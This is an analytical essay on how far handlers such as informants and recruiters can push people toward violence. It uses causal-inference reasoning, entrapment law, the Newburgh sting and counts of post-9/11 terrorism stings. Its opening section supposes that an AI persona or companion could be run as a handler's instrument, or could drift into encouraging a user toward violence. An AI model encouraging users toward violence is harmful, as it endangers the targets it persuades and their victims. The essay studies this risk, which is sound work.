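# How far a persuasive handler can push people toward violence, and what this implies for AI personas

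## What a handler is and how to measure a handler's effect

A handler is a person who builds a sustained relationship with someone in order to direct what that person does. Undercover police officers, informants and recruiters for armed groups can all act as handlers. AI systems could in principle play a similar role, since people now have long, trusting conversations with them. When someone acts violently after months of encouragement from a handler, it can be hard to tell from outside how much the encouragement contributed. The attacker may have wanted violence long before meeting the handler, or may never have considered it until the handler suggested it.

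### Terms

The target is the person the handler tries to push toward violence, and the victim is the person the target attacks. *The Concept of Entrapment* (Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, 2017) also uses the word "target", whether the tempter works for the police or is a private body such as a media organisation. Inducement is whatever the handler adds to push the target: persuasion, affection, money, threats or repeated requests. Predisposition is the target's readiness to commit the crime before the handler appeared, though courts give the word a more technical sense. Entrapment is a legal finding that the state caused a crime in a way the law does not allow, and the test for it differs by country.

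Police use "handler" more narrowly. In the Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), the UK guidance on informants and undercover officers, the handler is the officer who directs an informant day to day, records what the informant reports and looks after the informant's welfare. In the wider sense, an informant who befriends and steers a suspect is the handler, and the suspect is the target. Under the code, a child whom officials send into a shop once to buy alcohol probably forms no relationship with the shopkeeper, but an operative who returns several times to win the shopkeeper's trust does.

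In a sting, undercover police or their informant offer a target the chance to commit a crime under their control. *Sting Operations, Undercover Agents, and Entrapment* (Hay, 2005) describes the informant as a private citizen working covertly for the authorities, often an offender hoping for a lighter sentence. Unlike plain surveillance, a sting encourages the target to commit the crime. Hay counts as encouragement anything that creates an apparent opportunity for crime or makes crime easier or more attractive. This definition is wide enough to cover both an officer who offers a stranger something illegal to buy and one who spends a year wearing down somebody's reluctance.

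An AI persona is a consistent character that an AI system plays in conversation. An AI companion is a persona that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant over time. If someone who wants violence runs the persona, that person is the handler and the persona is the instrument. If a persona drifts into encouraging violence without anyone intending it, it has no obvious purpose, so "handler" fits it only loosely. A count of the violence that a persona adds does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it applies in both cases.

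### Four things a handler may do

When a target with a handler turns violent, the handler may have done any of the following, usually in some mixture:

- Found someone already willing. The handler tries many people and stays with the one who was inclined to act.
- Changed what someone wants, so that a target who had no wish to hurt anyone comes to have one.
- Removed doubts and delays. The target already wanted to act in some sense but kept hesitating, and the handler's attention kept the plan alive.
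- Supplied material help, meaning weapons, money, transport or plans, as distinct from persuasion.

A handler who only searches for people who are already willing can look very persuasive, because everyone who stays in contact is willing and nobody sees the people who dropped out. Hay treats this kind of search as one of the two main purposes of stings, along with deterrence, but warns that a sting can also lure generally law-abiding people into offences they would not otherwise have committed.

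For petty crime, an opportunity may be enough to make someone offend who otherwise would not. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes studies in which people sold stolen goods in bars and other places. A remarkably high proportion of ordinary customers were prepared to buy, and would not have committed the offence without the offer. Buying stolen goods takes a moment and hurts nobody in the room, so the finding is weak evidence about violence. It is still a reason not to assume that everyone who accepts such an offer was already looking for one.

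Criminologists have debated a similar problem with gangs. Gang members commit more violent crime than other young people, either because gangs attract violent boys (selection) or because membership makes boys violent (facilitation). In *Role of Juvenile Gangs in Facilitating Delinquent Behavior*, Thornberry, Krohn and colleagues (1993) used data on boys in the Rochester Youth Development Study to test both explanations and a mixed one they called enhancement. Gang members had higher rates of offences against persons only while they were active in the gang. If selection were the whole explanation, their rates would also have been higher before and after membership. A 2008 review by Krohn and Thornberry, cited in the conference paper *Advancing and Testing the Interactive Gang Enhancement Model of Delinquency*, found a minor selection effect and a major facilitation effect.

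This is decent evidence that other people can make someone violent, as well as attract those who already are. It is weaker evidence about handlers, because a gang provides rivals, status and probably weapons along with any encouragement. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of changed desires from the effect of material help. A boy may also join in the same year that other things in his life go wrong, and those could contribute to his violence too.

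### From talk to harm

A person can go from talk to agreement, preparation, attempt and completed harm, and each stage needs its own count because the numbers fall quickly from one to the next. *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 5,726 Chinese school students aged 12 to 18 about the previous six months. It found that 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% plans, 1.3% preparation and 0.6% attempts, or roughly one reported attempt for every sixteen students who reported thoughts. The figure for attempts is probably too high. It equals 600 per 100,000 in half a year, while the same paper cites a homicide rate of 11.7 per 100,000 among Americans aged 15 to 24 in 2010. Some of the gap arises because attempts outnumber killings and the countries differ, but students filling in a questionnaire presumably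 also define "attempt" more loosely than a court does.

A handler's messages capture agreement better than any other stage, but agreement is weak evidence that someone would act. Research on ordinary behaviour, such as exercise and taking medication, finds that intentions predict behaviour only partly. Sheeran and Webb's *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies. When experimenters changed people's intentions by a medium-to-large amount, behaviour changed only by a small-to-medium amount. Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act but then forget, put it off, miss the opportunity, skip the preparation, or have second thoughts when the time comes.

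Intentions that rest on social pressure predict behaviour less well than intentions that rest on a person's own beliefs about the outcome, and a "yes" that a handler gets by asking repeatedly looks like a clear case of social pressure. The best sign that someone will follow through is an intention that stays stable over time, which a single agreement cannot show. None of this research concerned violence, which is harder and more frightening than going to the gym, so the gap between intention and action is probably wider there. But a handler may narrow that gap by messaging the target every day to deal with their second thoughts, which is support that people who intend to exercise do not usually have.

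Threats can be a sign of later violence. *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2008) followed 613 people convicted of making such threats. Within ten years, 44% had a further conviction for violence and 19 people (3%) had committed homicide. Most did not kill anyone, but 3% is a very high homicide rate, although the study included only people whose threats somebody had taken seriously.

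### Counting added acts

Added acts are violent acts that happen with the handler and would not have happened without one. Suppose a handler approaches $N$ people. A share $p_0$ of them would act anyway, and a share $p_1$ act with the handler. Then:

$$\text{added acts} = N(p_1 - p_0)$$

As an invented example, let $N$ be 10,000, $p_0$ be 1 in 100,000 and $p_1$ be 1 in 1,000. The expected number of acts is 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 with the handler and 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 without, so the handler adds 9.9 expected acts. The risk rises a hundredfold, yet 99.9% of the people approached still do nothing. Both figures describe the same result, but the first alone makes the handler sound irresistible and the second alone makes the handler sound harmless.

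The result also depends heavily on $N$. At the same rates, a handler who can keep up only twenty relationships adds about 0.02 acts, or one act for every fifty such handlers.

The quantity $p_0$ is hard to define precisely because "without the handler" could mean several things. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of a woman who takes two aspirins for a headache. Otherwise, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head, and the effect of the aspirins isn't precisely defined until someone chooses which alternative to compare. For a target, the alternative might be no contact with anyone, a different recruiter, or the same propaganda read alone. The handler's effect also depends on the time period, since bringing an attack forward by a year adds an act to this year's count but may add none to the decade's.

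The formula also gives a net figure, so people who would have acted alone but do not act with the handler cancel out some of the added acts. This seems unlikely to matter much with a recruiter, but it might with police. *Criminal Solicitation, Entrapment, and the Enforcement of Law* (Miceli, 2005) lists diverting some offenders from actual crimes as a benefit of undercover solicitation. If we count only acts that harm real victims, $p_1$ in a sting could therefore be lower than $p_0$.

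We cannot observe whether a handler made the difference for a particular attacker, because we never see what that person would have done without the handler. Dawid and colleagues show how group rates can still put limits on how likely this is. In their example, 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without it. Of every 100 people who take aspirin, 30 recover, and at most 12 of those would have recovered anyway, so the aspirin made the difference for at least 18. The chance that it cured any one of the 30 is therefore between 60% and 100%, and the trial data cannot narrow it further. In general, the lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, $p_1/p_0$. In the invented handler example, RR is 100, so the chance that the handler made the difference for any one of the ten attackers is at least 99%.

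A risk ratio above 2 puts the probability that the exposure caused the outcome above one half, which is why lawyers often treat a doubling of risk as proof on the balance of probabilities. A ratio below 2 does not show that the probability is below one half unless we also assume that the exposure never prevents the outcome. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives the rule that holds under this assumption: the probability is at least 50% exactly when the risk at least doubles.

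All of this assumes that the people with a handler would otherwise have been as likely to act as the people without one. Handlers break that assumption by choosing promising targets. Suppose the 10,000 people in the example were a hand-picked group in which 1 in 2,000 would have acted anyway, but an analyst used the general rate of 1 in 100,000. The analyst would attribute 9.9 of the ten acts to the handler, when the true figure is 5.

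### The missing denominator

Estimating $p_1$ requires knowing how many people handlers approached, including those who refused. This number is almost always missing, because someone who ignores a recruiter's message or drifts away after a week generates no court file or news report. If investigators find twelve attackers who each had a handler, the handlers may have approached twenty people or two million. The implied $p_1$ would be 60% in the first case and 6 in a million in the second.

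Research on violent extremism has long had a related problem, a shortage of control groups. Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, cite a systematic review that found 50 empirical studies of factors associated with violent extremism, only six of which had control groups. They warn that designs without an adequate comparison probably overpredict violence. To supply one, they surveyed 2,108 members of the general public and compared them with 125 lone-actor terrorists. Some differences were expected, such as the terrorists' greater exposure to extremism. But stressful situations were more common among the general public, which studying terrorists alone could not have shown. The survey gives base rates for traits and experiences, but not the number of people a handler has approached.

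In principle, researchers could supply the denominator by randomly assigning people to a handler or to no handler and counting the violence in each group. But to measure $p_1$ directly, they would have to encourage people towards real violence and let them carry it out, which no ethical study can do. If they stepped in before anyone got hurt, they would be measuring agreement or preparation instead. Violence can also be too rare to study this way. If a handler doubled a risk of 1 in 100,000, an experiment would need more than two million people in each group to detect the change reliably.

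The existing evidence is partial. Stings record agreement and preparation, but police select the targets and try to end the operation before anyone is harmed. Laboratory studies of obedience can assign people at random, but the harm has to be fake. Files on remotely directed attackers mostly cover only people who agreed. None of these sources provides $N$, $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the same group of people.

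## Predisposition and inducement in entrapment law

For about a century, courts have had to decide whether an undercover officer or informant persuaded an innocent person to commit a crime or found someone already willing. A judge or jury decides this for one defendant at a time, with no rates to compare, so they rely on what the defendant said and did and on how the police behaved. US federal courts put most weight on the defendant's state of mind, while courts in Canada and England, and the European Court of Human Rights, put most weight on police conduct.

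### The American test

Entrapment is a defence in US federal law if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not predisposed to commit it. Once the defendant shows inducement, the prosecution has to prove predisposition beyond a reasonable doubt. Judge Jon Newman gives the history in the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)* (2013), an appeal ruling on an FBI sting in Newburgh, New York. Until 1932, inducement alone was enough to defeat a prosecution. In *Sorrells v. United States* that year, the Supreme Court turned to the defendant's state of mind. It barred prosecution where the "criminal design" began with government officers who then lured the accused into the crime.

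A year later Judge Learned Hand listed three ways to prove predisposition: similar crimes in the past, an "already formed design" to commit this crime or one like it, or ready agreement when the offer came. In 1952, in George Sherman's first appeal, Hand wrote more simply that the prosecution wins if the accused was "ready and willing" to commit the offence whenever the opportunity arose. The Supreme Court threw out Sherman's later conviction in 1958, but federal courts in New York still use Hand's list.

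Ready agreement is odd evidence of a prior state of mind because, as Newman concedes in a footnote, a quick "yes" can come from someone who has wanted to commit the crime for years or from someone who had never thought of it. He tentatively justifies relying on such agreement by saying that juries convict people who they believe would commit the crime "if solicited by someone other than a government agent". This compares the sting with solicitation by another recruiter, though the more obvious comparison is with no recruiter at all.

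In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the prosecution had to prove Jacobson was predisposed to commit the crime before government agents first approached him. Agents, some of them posing as fictitious organisations, had written to him repeatedly for 26 months before he ordered child pornography. The Court found that the prosecution had failed to prove a predisposition independent of their letters.

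The date at which courts assess predisposition matters a great deal for handlers. Before *Jacobson*, most courts considered the target's state of mind at the moment before inducement, and the Second Circuit had ruled in 1983 that befriending a target ahead of an offer is not inducement. An officer could therefore have spent months befriending a target, and the prosecution could have relied on whatever attitudes the target held by the end. After *Jacobson*, courts consider the target's state of mind before first contact. Newman found the Court's support for this date "curious" but applied it. The Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases*, part of its manual for prosecutors, describes the facts of *Jacobson* as unusual.

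Prosecutors can still use what a target says after first contact if it is independent of the government's efforts. The Newburgh case depended almost entirely on that exception.

### Posner's positional test

In *U.S. v. Hollingsworth*, Posner (1994) held that willingness alone does not prove predisposition when the defendant could never have carried out the crime. He wrote for a 6–5 majority of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The defendants' offshore finance business had attracted no customer except the undercover agent. In *Witch Doctors and Battleship Stalkers*, Preis summarises the ruling as finding that they had no underworld contacts, financial skill or access to foreign banks, and were "objectively harmless".

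Under Posner's rule, a defendant's training, experience, occupation or acquaintances must make it likely that some criminal would have induced him if the government had not. For example, a public official is in a position to take a bribe, and a gun dealer is in a position to make an illegal sale. McAdams notes in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth* that Posner read this requirement into *Jacobson* as a fundamental change the Supreme Court had made without announcing it.

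Newman rejected the rule. He argued that someone who wants to commit terrorist acts should not escape punishment just because he had no way to get a missile, and that the government need not leave him at large until a real terrorist supplies one. He also doubted that being in a position to commit a crime reveals anything about a person's state of mind. Members of Congress who took bribes in the Abscam stings were well placed to take them, but that did not show whether they had ever considered doing so before.

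Courts have not widely adopted the rule, and the Ninth Circuit also rejected it. Preis counts the Fifth Circuit as the third appeals court to reject it. But in the case of a defendant named Brace, the Fifth Circuit said it could not address the point because nobody had raised it in time. In 2014 the Seventh Circuit reheard another entrapment case because of "some confusion" in its own rulings.

The positional test fits elaborate violent plots, since few people can obtain a missile, but it fits simple attacks badly because almost everyone is in a position to hurt somebody without special contacts.

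### The Newburgh sting

The informant in Newburgh was Shahed Hussain, who had started cooperating with the government to avoid deportation after a 2003 fraud conviction. By June 2008 he was attending a local mosque on FBI instructions, posing as a wealthy Pakistani businessman. On 13 June James Cromitie walked up to him in the car park. Cromitie earned less than $14,000 a year on a Walmart night shift and had a string of convictions for petty drug offences. According to Hussain, Cromitie said at that first meeting that he wanted to die like a martyr and "do something to America".

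Nobody recorded the conversation, and the trial judge in *U.S. v. Cromitie*, McMahon (2011), counted five meetings before the FBI began taping in October. She also found that the FBI opened its investigation without checking what Cromitie had told Hussain. Cromitie had said that his father was Afghan, that he had been to Afghanistan three times, and that he had spent fifteen years in prison for shooting a drug dealer's son. All of this was false, and he had no record of violent crime.

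Cromitie was less committed on tape than Hussain had reported. The FBI had asked Hussain to get him to repeat his earlier statements, but at the first recorded meeting Cromitie did not mention martyrdom. He said that if the two of them died trying to do something, "it's not gonna change anything". A week later he said that he did not want to go to Afghanistan. He made many violently antisemitic remarks, as did Hussain. His statements on 29 October were inconsistent. By McMahon's account, he gave an equivocal answer when Hussain asked whether he would go to jihad, but Newman quotes him as saying the same day, "I'm gonna go all the way."

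The two men met at least ten more times before the end of the year. Cromitie said he would like to "get a synagogue", and when Hussain told him to pick a target, he suggested Stewart Airport, which had an Air National Guard base. But whenever Hussain asked him to find recruits, get guns or carry out surveillance, Cromitie did nothing. Promises of paradise had no effect, and when Hussain began offering a BMW and cash in December, Cromitie still did nothing.

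Hussain was then abroad from 18 December to 22 February. While he was away, the FBI agent running the case told airport officials that Cromitie was unlikely to act without Hussain's support. When Hussain returned, Cromitie admitted, "I just dropped everything", but said he still wanted to go ahead. Around this time, McMahon found, Hussain offered him as much as $250,000, although the FBI had authorised $5,000 for each defendant. On 24 February Cromitie went with Hussain to photograph the airport. Cromitie then avoided Hussain for six weeks and refused his calls, and the FBI concluded that the investigation had gone cold.

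Cromitie called Hussain on 5 April. He had lost his job and had sold the camera Hussain bought him for surveillance. "I have to try to make some money," he said, and Hussain reminded him of the $250,000. Hussain claimed at trial that the figure was a code word, but neither McMahon nor the appeal court believed him. Hussain's other offers included a $70,000 barber shop and a family holiday in Puerto Rico. When the two met on 7 April, Hussain pressed for an answer and Cromitie agreed to go forward.

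Within three weeks Cromitie and the first man he brought in, David Williams, had recruited Onta Williams and Laguerre Payen. The three recruits were to be lookouts. The government supplied three fake bombs, two fake missiles, cars, phones and cameras, and did all the driving. On 20 May 2009 Hussain drove the four men to the Bronx, where Cromitie placed the fake bombs in cars that the FBI had parked outside two synagogues. Agents arrested all four moments later. The jury deliberated for eight days, rejected the entrapment defence and convicted them. Each received 25 years, the mandatory minimum for the missile charges.

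This sequence gives some evidence about what motivated Cromitie. Months of friendship and religious argument got him to talk but not to prepare, and he still made no preparations while the handler was away for nine weeks. The large cash offer got him to go on one surveillance trip, after which he hid. He committed himself only once he was also out of work and broke. McMahon thought in 2011 that religious conviction had not been enough and that money was decisive. That is probably right, but the job loss and the renewed offer came too close together to separate their effects, and nine weeks is limited evidence of what Cromitie would have done alone.

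### Whether a grievance is a design

On appeal, the government argued that Hussain had not induced Cromitie, but all three judges found that he had. They also agreed that Cromitie had committed no similar crimes and had not readily accepted Hussain's proposal. That left only one of Hand's three ways of showing predisposition, an "already formed design".

Newman, writing for the majority, held that because terrorism covers such varied acts, the design can be broad and "need be only a rather generalized idea or intent to inflict harm" on US interests. He found that intent in Cromitie's remarks on the first day and said his later recorded statements made its meaning clear. Cromitie had told Hussain that he had wanted to do something in America "since I was 7" and that on the day of judgment he would deny that Hussain had enticed him. Newman treated these statements as independent of the inducement.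 He added that al-Qaeda's recruits probably don't arrive with specific targets in mind either, but are receptive to a recruiter, who may need a week or several months to win them over.

Jacobs (2013), in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)*, dissented and would have reversed Cromitie's conviction. He wrote that a sense of grievance is not a formed design: "These disquiets are common, and in most people will never combust." He answered the point that Cromitie had wanted to attack since the age of seven with "When I was seven, I wanted to be a fireman." He argued that a design should have to be advanced enough to predict what someone will do about as well as past crimes or immediate agreement do. He also thought that the majority had left the defence unworkable, because entrapment consists of turning a vague idea into an act, and if the vague idea proves predisposition, the defendant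 always loses.

The two judges also read the transcripts differently. Jacobs argued that Cromitie named targets because Hussain kept badgering him to make a plan. Newman answered that Hussain's prompts were mild and that Cromitie had volunteered the remark about a synagogue while watching television coverage of the Mumbai attack.

Jacobs's view seems stronger as a prediction of violence. Hostile talk is far more common than attacks, and Cromitie had reasons to exaggerate to a rich man who was looking for a terrorist. He falsely told Hussain that he had bombed a police station. If he invented a violent past for Hussain, his statements about how long he had wanted to attack are also weak evidence. Newman's reasoning is better suited to stopping people whom a real recruiter might reach, which is a different aim from predicting what they would do alone.

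All three appeal judges agreed that the other three defendants had no case for entrapment, because they joined within days. In a recorded call that the court had not admitted as evidence, David Williams told his father that his entrapment defence was "dead" because he had said yes the first time. The men who needed the least persuasion therefore had the weakest defence, while Cromitie, who stalled for months, came within one vote of winning. Yet nobody produced evidence that the other three had considered terrorism before Cromitie approached them.

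### The trial judge's later rulings

McMahon had said at sentencing that there would have been no crime "except the government instigated it, planned it, and brought it to fruition". The Second Circuit accepted that the record fully supported this statement. Newman took her to mean that Cromitie would not have planned and carried out an elaborate bombing on his own. He thought Cromitie could still have been predisposed to join in "if approached by a real terrorist recruiter".

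In *United States v. Williams*, McMahon (2023) granted the three lookouts compassionate release in July 2023, after more than 14 years in custody. She wrote that "the real lead conspirator was the United States" and that the government had added the missile plot to guarantee 25-year sentences. Sisak and Peltz reported in *Judge orders release of 3 of ‘Newburgh Four’ and assails FBI’s role* that the order would take effect in three months. In *United States of America v. James Cromitie*, McMahon (2024) cut Cromitie's sentence to time served plus 90 days on 19 January 2024. She thought it "highly likely" that without the sting he would have lived out his life in Newburgh, perhaps in and out of jail for petty offences, and never committed anything remotely similar. The convictions stand because a judge cannot reopen them on a compassionate release motion.

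The judge's assessment of Cromitie softened over the years. In 2011 she described his decision to call Hussain in April as the single most damning fact about him, and she declined to decide why he had gone silent before that. In 2024 she wrote that he had been hiding to escape the pressure. At the original sentencing she told him that she would not have given him less than 25 years in any case, but by 2024 she put 15 years at the upper end of what she would have chosen. The evidence about the sting had not changed, yet even a judge who knew the record thoroughly could change her mind about how much to blame the target.

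### Tests of police conduct

Courts outside the United States mostly avoid having to decide what was in the target's mind before first contact. In *Regina v Haroon Ali Syed*, three English judges compared the main authorities (Gross, Davis and Garnham, 2018).

In *R v Mack* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police can entrap someone in two ways. They may offer the person a chance to commit a crime without reasonable suspicion and outside any genuine inquiry, which the Court called "random virtue-testing". Or they may have good grounds to make the offer but go further and induce the offence. In *Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, asked as a guide whether the police had given the defendant no more than an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. Persistence by the police is not always entrapment, since, as Lord Hutton observed, drug dealers rarely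 sell to strangers who ask only once.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar position in *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal*, in which two undercover officers had asked a man to supply drugs. The court found that the officers had no good reason to suspect him, that there was no sign he was predisposed to the offence and that no judge had supervised the operation. It concluded that the officers had instigated the offence and that his trial was unfair. It found another violation in *Ramanauskas v Lithuania*, in which undercover agents repeated the offer of a bribe that a prosecutor had at first refused.

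| | Main question | Who has to prove it | If the defendant succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Was the defendant ready to commit the crime before agents approached him? | The defendant shows inducement, then the prosecution proves predisposition | Acquittal |
| Canada | Did the police have grounds for the offer, and did they go beyond making it? | The defendant | The judge stays (halts) the prosecution |
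| England | Did the police do more than offer an unexceptional opportunity? | The defendant | Normally, the judge stays the prosecution |
| European Court of Human Rights | Did the police incite an offence that would not otherwise have happened? | The prosecution, unless the allegation is wholly improbable | The Court finds a violation of the right to a fair trial |

Haroon Syed's case shows the English approach applied to a terrorist plot. From 13 April 2016, MI5 officers posed online as "Abu Yusuf". Syed, who was in his late teens, said he had got Abu Yusuf's details from someone called "Abu Isa". In the first exchange he raised "the opp", which the prosecution took to mean an attack, and asked whether Abu Yusuf could get "the gear". Over the following months he kept asking for guns or a bomb. He applied for a bank loan that he did not intend to repay, and when the bank declined it he handed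 an officer £150. He researched crowded places in London without any prompting. Police arrested him on 8 September, and he pleaded guilty after the trial judge refused to stop the prosecution. He received a life sentence with a minimum of 16 and a half years, less time spent in custody.

Gross and colleagues refused Syed leave to appeal, finding that he had "pressed and chased" the officers and that they had mostly responded to him. In Newburgh, the informant did the chasing, at least until April 2009. Who pursues whom is a useful sign of whether a handler is creating a plan or joining one, and an outsider can see this in the messages without guessing what the target was thinking.

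It is less useful when the messages start late. Syed's lawyers argued that Abu Isa and two other people online had groomed him before handing him over to the officer. A psychiatrist called him an "easy target for recruitment", and college staff had worried about grooming since his brother's arrest for terrorist offences in November 2014. The judges held that events before 13 April were irrelevant on the facts, since the prosecution did not rely on them and Syed had given no evidence about them. That was a reasonable answer to the legal question of how the state had behaved, but it leaves open whether an earlier handler unconnected to the state had given him the idea of an attack.

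### What a verdict shows about causation

Newman's comparison with a real recruiter can be written out in the notation used earlier, where $p_0$ is the chance that a target would have acted without the handler. Let $a$ be the chance that he acts if no recruiter ever reaches him, $q$ the chance that a real recruiter does reach him, and $r$ the chance that he acts if one does. Without the sting:

$$p_0 = (1 - q)\,a + q\,r$$

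A finding of predisposition, as Newman understands it, mostly means that $r$ is high. Posner's positional test adds a requirement about $q$, that some criminal would probably have come along. Neither finding gives a value for $a$. Suppose that for some man $r$ is 1 in 2, $q$ is 1 in 1,000 and $a$ is 1 in 100,000. Then $p_0$ is about 1 in 2,000. A jury could correctly call this man predisposed even though he would almost certainly never have hurt anyone.

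By the same numbers, predisposition is a poor guide to how much a real handler contributes. If a terrorist recruiter reached this man, his risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2, and the recruiter would have caused nearly all of it. A handler has the greatest effect on a man who is highly receptive to recruiters but would never act alone, yet in court that receptiveness counts as evidence that he was ready all along.

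Entrapment defences in US terrorism cases nearly always fail, and a failed defence may not involve any finding about predisposition. In a case the Seventh Circuit reheard in 2014, a defendant named Mayfield had described an informant's long campaign to recruit him for a robbery and his repeated refusals. The trial judge did not let him argue entrapment, so the jury convicted him without considering it. In England the burden of proof is on the defendant, so he can lose because he did not prove enough. A court may even accept that the defendant would not have committed the offence without the state's involvement and still let the prosecution continue. In *R v Latif*, a drug-trafficking case from the 1990s, Lord Steyn noted that the defendant would probably not have committed that particular offence without an informant and customs officers. He still weighed the public interest in trying serious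 crimes against the integrity of the courts when considering whether to stay the prosecution.

US judges take the same approach when defendants argue that the government's behaviour was too outrageous to allow a conviction. McMahon had to reject that argument in 2011 partly because the Second Circuit had already ruled that the answer "cannot depend on the degree to which" the government induced the crime. She could therefore believe that the FBI had created the whole plot and still uphold the convictions.

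Successful claims are just as hard to interpret. Under *Mack*, a Canadian judge can stay a case because the police had no reason to approach the defendant, even if he accepted at once and was already planning something similar. Lord Nicholls wrote in *Looseley* that a defendant goes free "not because he is less culpable, although he may be", but because of what the police did. The stays that ended the prosecutions of John Nuttall and Amanda Korody in Canada and of a boy known as Thomas Carrick in Australia therefore do not establish that the defendants would have been harmless if left alone. *Teixeira de Castro* comes closest to a causal finding, because the Court said that nothing suggested the offence would have happened without the officers. But the Court based this on a lack of evidence, and these cases normally lack evidence about what someone would have done alone.

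## What prosecutions after undercover stings show

A single verdict is poor evidence of whether the target would have acted without the handler, but comparing several hundred cases could provide better evidence. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, US prosecutors have charged hundreds of people with terrorism offences after an informant or undercover agent approached them. Researchers have searched these cases for signs that the state created the crime. Such signs are common, but they are much better evidence of how the handler behaved than of what the target intended.

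### Twenty signs of entrapment

*Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, 2015) gives the most systematic count of possible entrapment. It covers 580 terrorism prosecutions from 2001 to 2014, 317 of which involved an informant or undercover agent. The researchers checked each of the 317 for twenty indicators, meaning facts or allegations that would support an entrapment defence, and found at least one in 264 cases. Those 264 cases averaged 5.3 indicators each, including 2.5 of the six that the researchers treated as core, according to *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* (BuzzFeed News).

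| Core indicator | Share of the 264 cases with any indicator | Share of all 317 informant cases |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant had no earlier terrorist activity | 63% | 52% |
| The government controlled the crime | 51% | 42% |
| The government proposed the crime | 50% | 42% |
| The informant used pressure or persuasion | 39% | 32% |
| The informant offered a material incentive | 31% | 26% |
| The defendant showed recorded reluctance | 13% | 11% |

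The right-hand column is the fairer one to quote. It can be calculated from the middle one because the other 53 cases had no indicators. In about half of the prosecutions with an informant, the defendant had no earlier terrorist activity, and in about two-fifths the government proposed the crime. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that informants mostly joined plots already under way.

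Some indicators rest on allegations that nobody proved at trial. A defence lawyer has every reason to allege that an informant pushed the client, and if the client pleads guilty, no jury decides whether that is true. The records can also understate pressure or reluctance, because informants sometimes leave conversations unrecorded, as in Newburgh. The 11% figure for reluctance is also low because it covers only people who were charged, and targets who stayed reluctant mostly never were.

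Tarik Shah, a jazz bassist and martial arts teacher in New York, had all six core indicators. A first informant made little progress with him. A second befriended him by asking for bass lessons, recorded him for more than two years and introduced him to Ali Soufan, an FBI agent posing as an al-Qaeda recruiter. Prosecutors charged that Shah had pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda and agreed to train fighters for $1,000 a week. He never gave that training, and he pleaded guilty in 2007.

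A case can have every core indicator and still involve a target who wanted to take part. On the indicators alone, the state seems to have led Shah into a crime he had no prior interest in. But Soufan told BuzzFeed News that the FBI had intelligence that Shah and a friend were trying to reach al-Qaeda. If Soufan is right, Shah was already looking for a recruiter when the FBI sent him one.

Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk also estimated how many prosecutions had stopped a genuine threat. A journalist had suggested 1% of terrorism cases. They put it at about 9% of all jihadi cases and 5% of those with informants, so the share in jihadi cases without informants must be above 9%. People with serious plans of their own may come to police attention without an informant's help, or informants may take over some real plots so early that nobody can later tell they were real. The estimate depends on a judgement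 about what each defendant would have done if nobody had intervened, and an FBI analyst reading the same files would probably arrive at a higher number.

### Differences between groups and periods

Cases with several indicators were more common among jihadi and left-wing defendants than among those on the extreme right, possibly because right-wing defendants were further along with their plans when the informant arrived. Norris (2019), in *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Investigations*, puts more weight on how the FBI behaved. He interviewed 37 people with close knowledge of stings, most of them attorneys. He concludes that new counterterrorism money and a belief that Muslims with radical opinions would eventually turn violent led agents to push Muslim targets harder. Only two of the interviewees had been FBI agents, so critics of the FBI may be overrepresented.

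Some historical evidence supports him. He cites a later comparison in which he and Grol-Prokopczyk found that stings increased both after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and after 2001, but strong entrapment claims increased only after 2001. Guidelines dating from 1976 had stopped informants from instigating crimes and limited stings to people already capable of terrorism, but the FBI dropped those limits after 2001. Another of their studies found more entrapment of non-white Muslims, particularly Black Muslims, than of white Muslims and non-Muslims.

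The proportion of sting defendants who look harmless depends heavily on whom the police approach and how hard they push, so a figure from the years after 2001 is not a general measure of how easily people can be talked into violence.

### Other counts, and the defence in court

In his book *The Terror Factory*, the journalist Trevor Aaronson counted 158 people charged after FBI stings. BuzzFeed News reports that he found 49 of them (31%) had joined plots that an agent provocateur working for the FBI had instigated. This is close to the roughly 30% of cases in which Norris reports numerous entrapment indicators. The two counts must cover many of the same prosecutions, so they aren't independent, but it is mildly reassuring that different definitions gave similar results.

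*Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing "Homegrown Terrorism"* (Aziz, 2023) uses a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims from 2001 to 2021. At least 290 of them (45%) involved stings. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk's figure is 55%, but they included defendants of every ideology and counted any case with an informant or undercover agent.

Aziz argues that the FBI manufactured a terrorist threat by steering vulnerable young men into plots that it planned and led. She explicitly leaves aside whether these men would have committed terrorism-related crimes if the government had left them alone or merely watched them. Estimating how many acts the stings added requires an answer to that question, which a larger database does not provide.

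Defendants raised entrapment before or during trial in only 36 of Aziz's cases, about one in eight of those with stings, and the defense never succeeded. Michael Steinbach, an assistant director of the FBI, rejected the findings of Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, telling BuzzFeed News that no court had ever said the FBI had entrapped someone.

The entrapment defence has, however, had some effects that a count of outright wins misses. Norris (2020), in *How Entrapment Still Matters*, finds that entrapment claims contributed to full or partial acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences in several terrorism cases. Prosecutors have also dropped charges and let convicted defendants go free to avoid losing to an entrapment defence at a retrial.

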